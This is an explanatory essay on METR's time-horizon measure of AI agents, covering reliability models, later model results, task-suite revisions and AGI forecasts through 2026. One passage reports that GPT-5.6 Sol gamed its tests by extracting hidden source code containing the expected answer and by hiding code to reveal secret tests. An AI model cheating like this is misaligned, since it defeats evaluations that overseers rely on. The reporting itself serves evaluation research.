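The LessWrong post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* mainly criticized readers who used the graph to support AGI before 2030. Its author thought the line had too few points. He also thought that important new ideas take people between a month and the length of a PhD, so even a straight extrapolation pointed to AGI between the mid-2030s and 2040. He further objected that the graph joins two kinds of model in one line. Base models, trained mainly to predict text, seemed to have stalled at tasks of a few minutes around 2023, and GPT-4o was little better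 than GPT-4. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then continued the rise by a different method. He added that if any method counts, chess engines belong at the top left of the graph, where they would flatten the line.

A commenter replied that the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached time horizons of 18 and 28 minutes, compared with 9 for GPT-4o. Neither is a reasoning model, so progress from the older approach had at most slowed. The commenter also asked why finding a second source of progress should make anyone expect less progress. Epoch AI later found that growth in METR's time horizons had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. This supports the author's view that something changed, but the change made the line steeper. In 2026, the author added a note saying that he seemed to have been wrong.

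He was also partly wrong about the people he criticised. One *AI 2027* author replied that the scenario was nearly finished before METR published, and that the graph had been a slight relief. Their median date for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028, though mostly for other reasons.

Even within software, a one-month horizon doesn't mean a model can do an engineer's job for a month. An employer would want more than a 50% success rate, and would compare the model with an employee who knows the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Dividing that by ten, roughly the gap between METR's contractors and its maintainers, gives a minute and a half. A one-month horizon is then 12.7 doublings away, which moves the date from June 2029 to July 2032.

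That adjustment is probably too large for long tasks, since someone new to the code has learned much of it by the end of a month. It also leaves out messy work and working with other people, which METR's data can't be used to correct for. Still, a month of self-contained software work without help would have been far beyond any agent in 2025, and even the later date was only seven years away.

### Reliability

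METR's 50% success rate is convenient for measurement, but many jobs need 99% or better. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert between the two. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

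$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

where h is its 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice.

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula predicts horizons of 19 minutes at 80%, 9 minutes at 90%, and 51 seconds at 99%. METR's figure for 80% was 15 minutes, so the formula is reasonably close at the only point anyone could check. With a seven-month doubling time, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. On METR's slower trend, models would therefore not reach a 99% horizon of one month on software tasks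 until about 2033.

Ord thought the fit suggested that a long task may be a chain of subtasks, where failing one fails the whole task, and that agents may be bad at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. The baseliners succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. He noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation without a chain of subtasks, in which a task's length works like a chess opponent's rating. This model fits the data about as well, so the fit alone is weak evidence about why agents fail.

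Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve,

$$p = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

where λ sets the time scale and k describes how the failure rate changes during the task. A k of 1 is Ord's original model, and a lower k means that failures become less likely as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had about 0.37. Newer models had improved almost entirely through λ.

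Agents are therefore better at very long tasks than Ord had first estimated, and worse at very short ones. If k is 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes has a 99% horizon of about three seconds, compared with 51 seconds under Ord's first estimate. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence, so the dates for highly reliable agents are also uncertain, even if the 50% trend continues exactly.

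### Mowshowitz's view

Mowshowitz commented only briefly on the graph. He wrote that, taken as a baseline, "it gets really out of hand rather quickly", and noted that the tasks covered only coding, not robotics or computer use. The issue opens by saying the graph shows the length of task that AIs can "reliably" do doubling every seven months, but the graph uses a 50% success rate, which is not reliable. Requiring 80% success moves the projected date for a month-long horizon from June 2029 to August 2030. He also described the measure as how long a coding task a model can do on its own "before crashing and burning", which could lead readers to think it measures how long the model keeps going, a reading METR later listed among the common misinterpretations of its work.

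The same issue covers a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AGI would arrive in five to ten years. Burleigh (2025) had reported it for *Fortune* on 18 March, in *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years before*. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*, Hassabis meant a system with "all the complicated capabilities that humans can" exhibit, and he thought it still needed quite a lot of research. Mowshowitz observed that this was slower than many people at the AI companies expected, and that some sceptics took it as proof of hype. Mowshowitz thought it showed the opposite, since matching humans at everything within ten years would be the most important event in history.

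The two forecasts are compatible. On METR's slower trend, the 50% time horizon for software would be about two and a half working months in March 2030 and about 80 working years in March 2035. Someone who accepts the trend and thinks AGI requires a horizon almost anywhere in that range can therefore agree with Hassabis. Someone who thinks the trend applies only to software can also agree with him.

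Mowshowitz thought the trend applied beyond software. He told Patel that agents were starting to stay coherent for more than short sprints outside coding, though unreliably. He presumed that a model able to stay coherent through a long coding task could do the same elsewhere, given the right scaffold and prompts. "How could it not?" he asked. One possible reason is that code gives an agent unusually good feedback. The agent can run a program, read the error message and try again, whereas someone organising a party may not find out about a mistake until the guests arrive. METR had found that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information. If part of an agent's apparent coherence comes from error messages, that part will not carry over to work that has none. Mowshowitz's proviso about the right scaffold also makes his claim hard to test, because any failure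 outside coding could be due to the scaffold.

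## What later models did to the forecasts, April 2025 to December 2026

One way to check the forecasts of March 2025 is to draw a line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that doubles every 212 days and compare later models with it. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was the first to land well above the line. The revised version of METR's paper gives o3 a 50% time horizon of 110 minutes, compared with 70 on the line. If METR's trend had not changed, METR put the probability of a result that far above it at 0.006. But adding o3 only shortened the doubling time from 212 days to 207, because a single model has little effect on a six-year trend.

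GPT-5 followed in August with a time horizon of 137 minutes, against 101 on the trend line. Brundage had predicted that GPT-5 would beat the trend if it could use a lot of test-time compute. METR limits how much text an agent can produce in a run but checks that the limit is not holding the model back, so his condition was roughly met. He was right, but the margin was small, and the line was well inside METR's interval of 68 to 281 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, reported that GPT-5's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 25 minutes, just under the 26 minutes projected by extending the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15.

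A commenter in the thread took the 25 minutes as strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, which projected an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter was right about that curve, since even Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an 80% time horizon of only a little over an hour. But by then the 50% time horizon was growing much faster.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (hours) | METR's interval | 212-day line | 104-day line |
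|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3–66 | 3.1 | 9.9 |

The measurements in the table come from TH1.1, the task suite that METR adopted in January 2026, which is why o3 and GPT-5 have longer horizons than METR first reported. The first three measurements predate METR's correction of March 2026, so they may be somewhat too high. The last column uses the doubling time METR had found for models from 2024 and early 2025, which turned out to fit later models better.

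Even people who had revised their forecasts to expect faster progress underestimated it. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the doubling time at about 135 days. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at that rate gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 5.8 hours, which is less than half the measured figure, though just inside the measurement's confidence interval. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of about 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her median within weeks, and in March she wrote that she had underestimated AI again.

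### New tasks, and then too few of them

METR (2026) built TH1.1 by adding 73 tasks to the original 170, removing 15 and revising 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that an agent could easily cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

Changing the tasks also changed the trend. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new doubling times are within the old margins of error. But METR had said it was more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizons themselves, and a partial change of tasks shortened the doubling times by about a fifth.

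Adding more long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals at first. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. For Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, it rose again to 5.5 times. METR can locate the drop in a model's success curve only from tasks the model often fails, and few of those were left for Opus 4.6. When METR's random resampling misses most of them, the fitted curve can extend far past the longest task, which is under 30 hours. The human completion times for the long tasks were also poorly supported, since METR had baselines for only five of the 31. Alexander Barry's re-analysis for METR found that counting every task longer than eight hours as eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%, so a few inflated task times do not explain the jump.

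In April 2026, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. A cheating run is not a success, but counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly.

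### The update of November 2026

METR published its next results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used a new suite, TH2, with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and with more open-ended work. According to The Information, as relayed by Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length was doubling every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, it is five times what the seven-month line gives for the day of the update. The 104-day line had reached 40 hours in early September. (Press reports compared the new rate with an original one of four months. That is the figure from TH1.1, and the graph of March 2025 had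 seven.)

Models did worse at work that requires judgement and gives no quick feedback. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. METR had begun using this kind of task before the update. Its five tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September included a set of conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model on a tight budget (METR, 2026).

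The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training rewards its successes. This works well when a program can check the answer and badly when it takes a year to find out whether a research direction was any good. Epoch AI had found the same division in its study of whether progress had sped up, where the three measures that showed an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics. The division also means that a task's length is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. In April 2026, agents rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a task METR counted as weeks of work, but in November agents could not design an evaluation that METR wanted to use.

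### Does the trend carry over to real work?

Mowshowitz had asked how coherence on long coding tasks could fail to carry over to other work. METR gave him some support in July 2025 with an analysis of nine benchmarks covering science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Horizons on these benchmarks grew about as fast as they did for software, though they differed enormously in length. But the analysis is little evidence about work that can't be scored automatically, because benchmarks leave such work out.

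METR's *Research* also lists less favourable results from that summer. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their own projects when they used AI tools. When METR assessed agents' code as a whole, much of the code that scored well on automatic tests was not ready for use because of missing tests, bad formatting or poor quality. Newer models still fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

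AI companies now publish some figures of their own. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI gave more detail two months later in a second post with the same title. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving running trained models. By comparison, a model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours should succeed on about 93% of three-hour tasks if β is 1, and on over 80% even with a much shallower curve.

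The technology writer Ramez Naam concluded that the extrapolations are badly misleading. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% time horizons from OpenAI's and Google's data on agents doing actual work inside the companies with estimates of what METR would have measured for the same models. The estimates were derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also compared the companies' figures with the estimated 26.7-hour horizon of the best model of 1 September and got ratios of 133 and 177, which imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fair ones because they compare horizons for the same models, but they still rest on converted benchmark scores rather than METR's measurements.

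METR's original paper gave reason to expect a gap of this kind, because it found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's own maintainers. If OpenAI's task lengths are those of its own researchers, that difference alone could account for most of the gap. OpenAI's figures suggest an internal horizon of a little over two hours at a 50% success rate, about one-eighteenth of a working week.

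The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Naam's addendum addresses the objection that some of the tasks were impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of them all. With β at 1, this would cut the 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, but the 50% horizon by only 30%. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. A factor of four on top of a factor of 5 to 18 would cover Naam's whole gap. But an employer has to live with the failures whatever their cause, so Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of a researcher's job.

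His claim about growth is harder to answer, because both of these effects shrink every horizon by a constant factor and don't change the doubling time. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. The best reply is that the tasks were changing too. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, so a three-hour task in October may have been harder for an agent than a three-hour task in June. METR's suite doesn't have this problem because it stays fixed between revisions. OpenAI could settle this by running its October agents on the June tasks. Until someone does, four months of data from one company is a reason to doubt that real work follows the trend, but not enough to estimate the difference.

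### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR had expected AI research to speed up once horizons reached tens of hours, and by late 2026 it was looking for that speedup directly. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work with internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

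The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

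Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

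Mowshowitz was surprised only by how many people the finding surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI develops better AI, less than a year away. He placed the speedup several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Mowshowitz conceded that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thought the unreleased models ruled that out.

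Mowshowitz also took METR to be implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence. METR was more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together. The extrapolation to recursive self-improvement is weaker still, because even with a twofold speedup on well-specified tasks, people could still be needed for the choices at which METR found models weak in its November tests. Mowshowitz did allow that the estimates might be wrong or that progress might hit a bottleneck.

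The time horizons do not show the same acceleration. METR's baseline period for Anthropic ends in October 2025, and by then horizons were already doubling every 89 to 109 days. If the pace had doubled again, the doubling time would have fallen to around 50 days, but METR reported 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The two measures may both be right, since they cover different models and the November update was about public ones. If so, the recent speedup is mostly inside the companies.

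### How the forecasts fared

Wildeford's forecast of 2027 for day-long tasks was too late. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026 on METR's central estimate, and the November results left little doubt that models had passed that mark. Brundage was right about GPT-5 and right that the 2024–2025 trend was the best guide.

METR's forecast of a one-month horizon in late 2029 now looks much too late. The horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, which is 2.1 doublings short of a month. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a month in July 2027. Even if growth immediately slowed to the old rate, it would reach a month around the end of January 2028, before METR's 80% interval begins. Wildeford's forecast of 2029 for month-long tasks looks late for the same reason.

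It is too early to judge Hanson's forecast of year-long projects in 2033, Wildeford's forecast of the same in 2031, or Kokotajlo's forecast of AGI in 2028. Barnes expected AI to be able to reliably do any software task lasting days by March 2030. If "reliably" means an 80% success rate, going from Claude Opus 4.6's hour or so to two working days takes about four doublings, and her forecast left four years for them. That puts it comfortably on course for tasks like METR's, but Naam's figures don't settle whether it will hold for messy work in existing code.

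It is also unclear whether growth is superexponential or has settled at a faster constant rate. The curve used earlier to illustrate Kokotajlo's view was too slow: it gave 10 hours for the day of the November update. With a first doubling of 140 days instead of 212, the curve gives 2.2 hours for GPT-5, 4.1 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, all within METR's intervals, and reaches 40 hours in October 2026. The line with a constant 104-day doubling time fits the same measurements about as well.

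The constant line and the superexponential curve reach a one-month horizon within two weeks of each other, in late March and early April 2027. The superexponential curve then reaches a working year in October 2027, when the constant line is at about 590 hours, and becomes infinite at the end of 2028. To tell the two apart, METR would need to measure horizons of several months reliably, which would require tasks of that length that people have completed.
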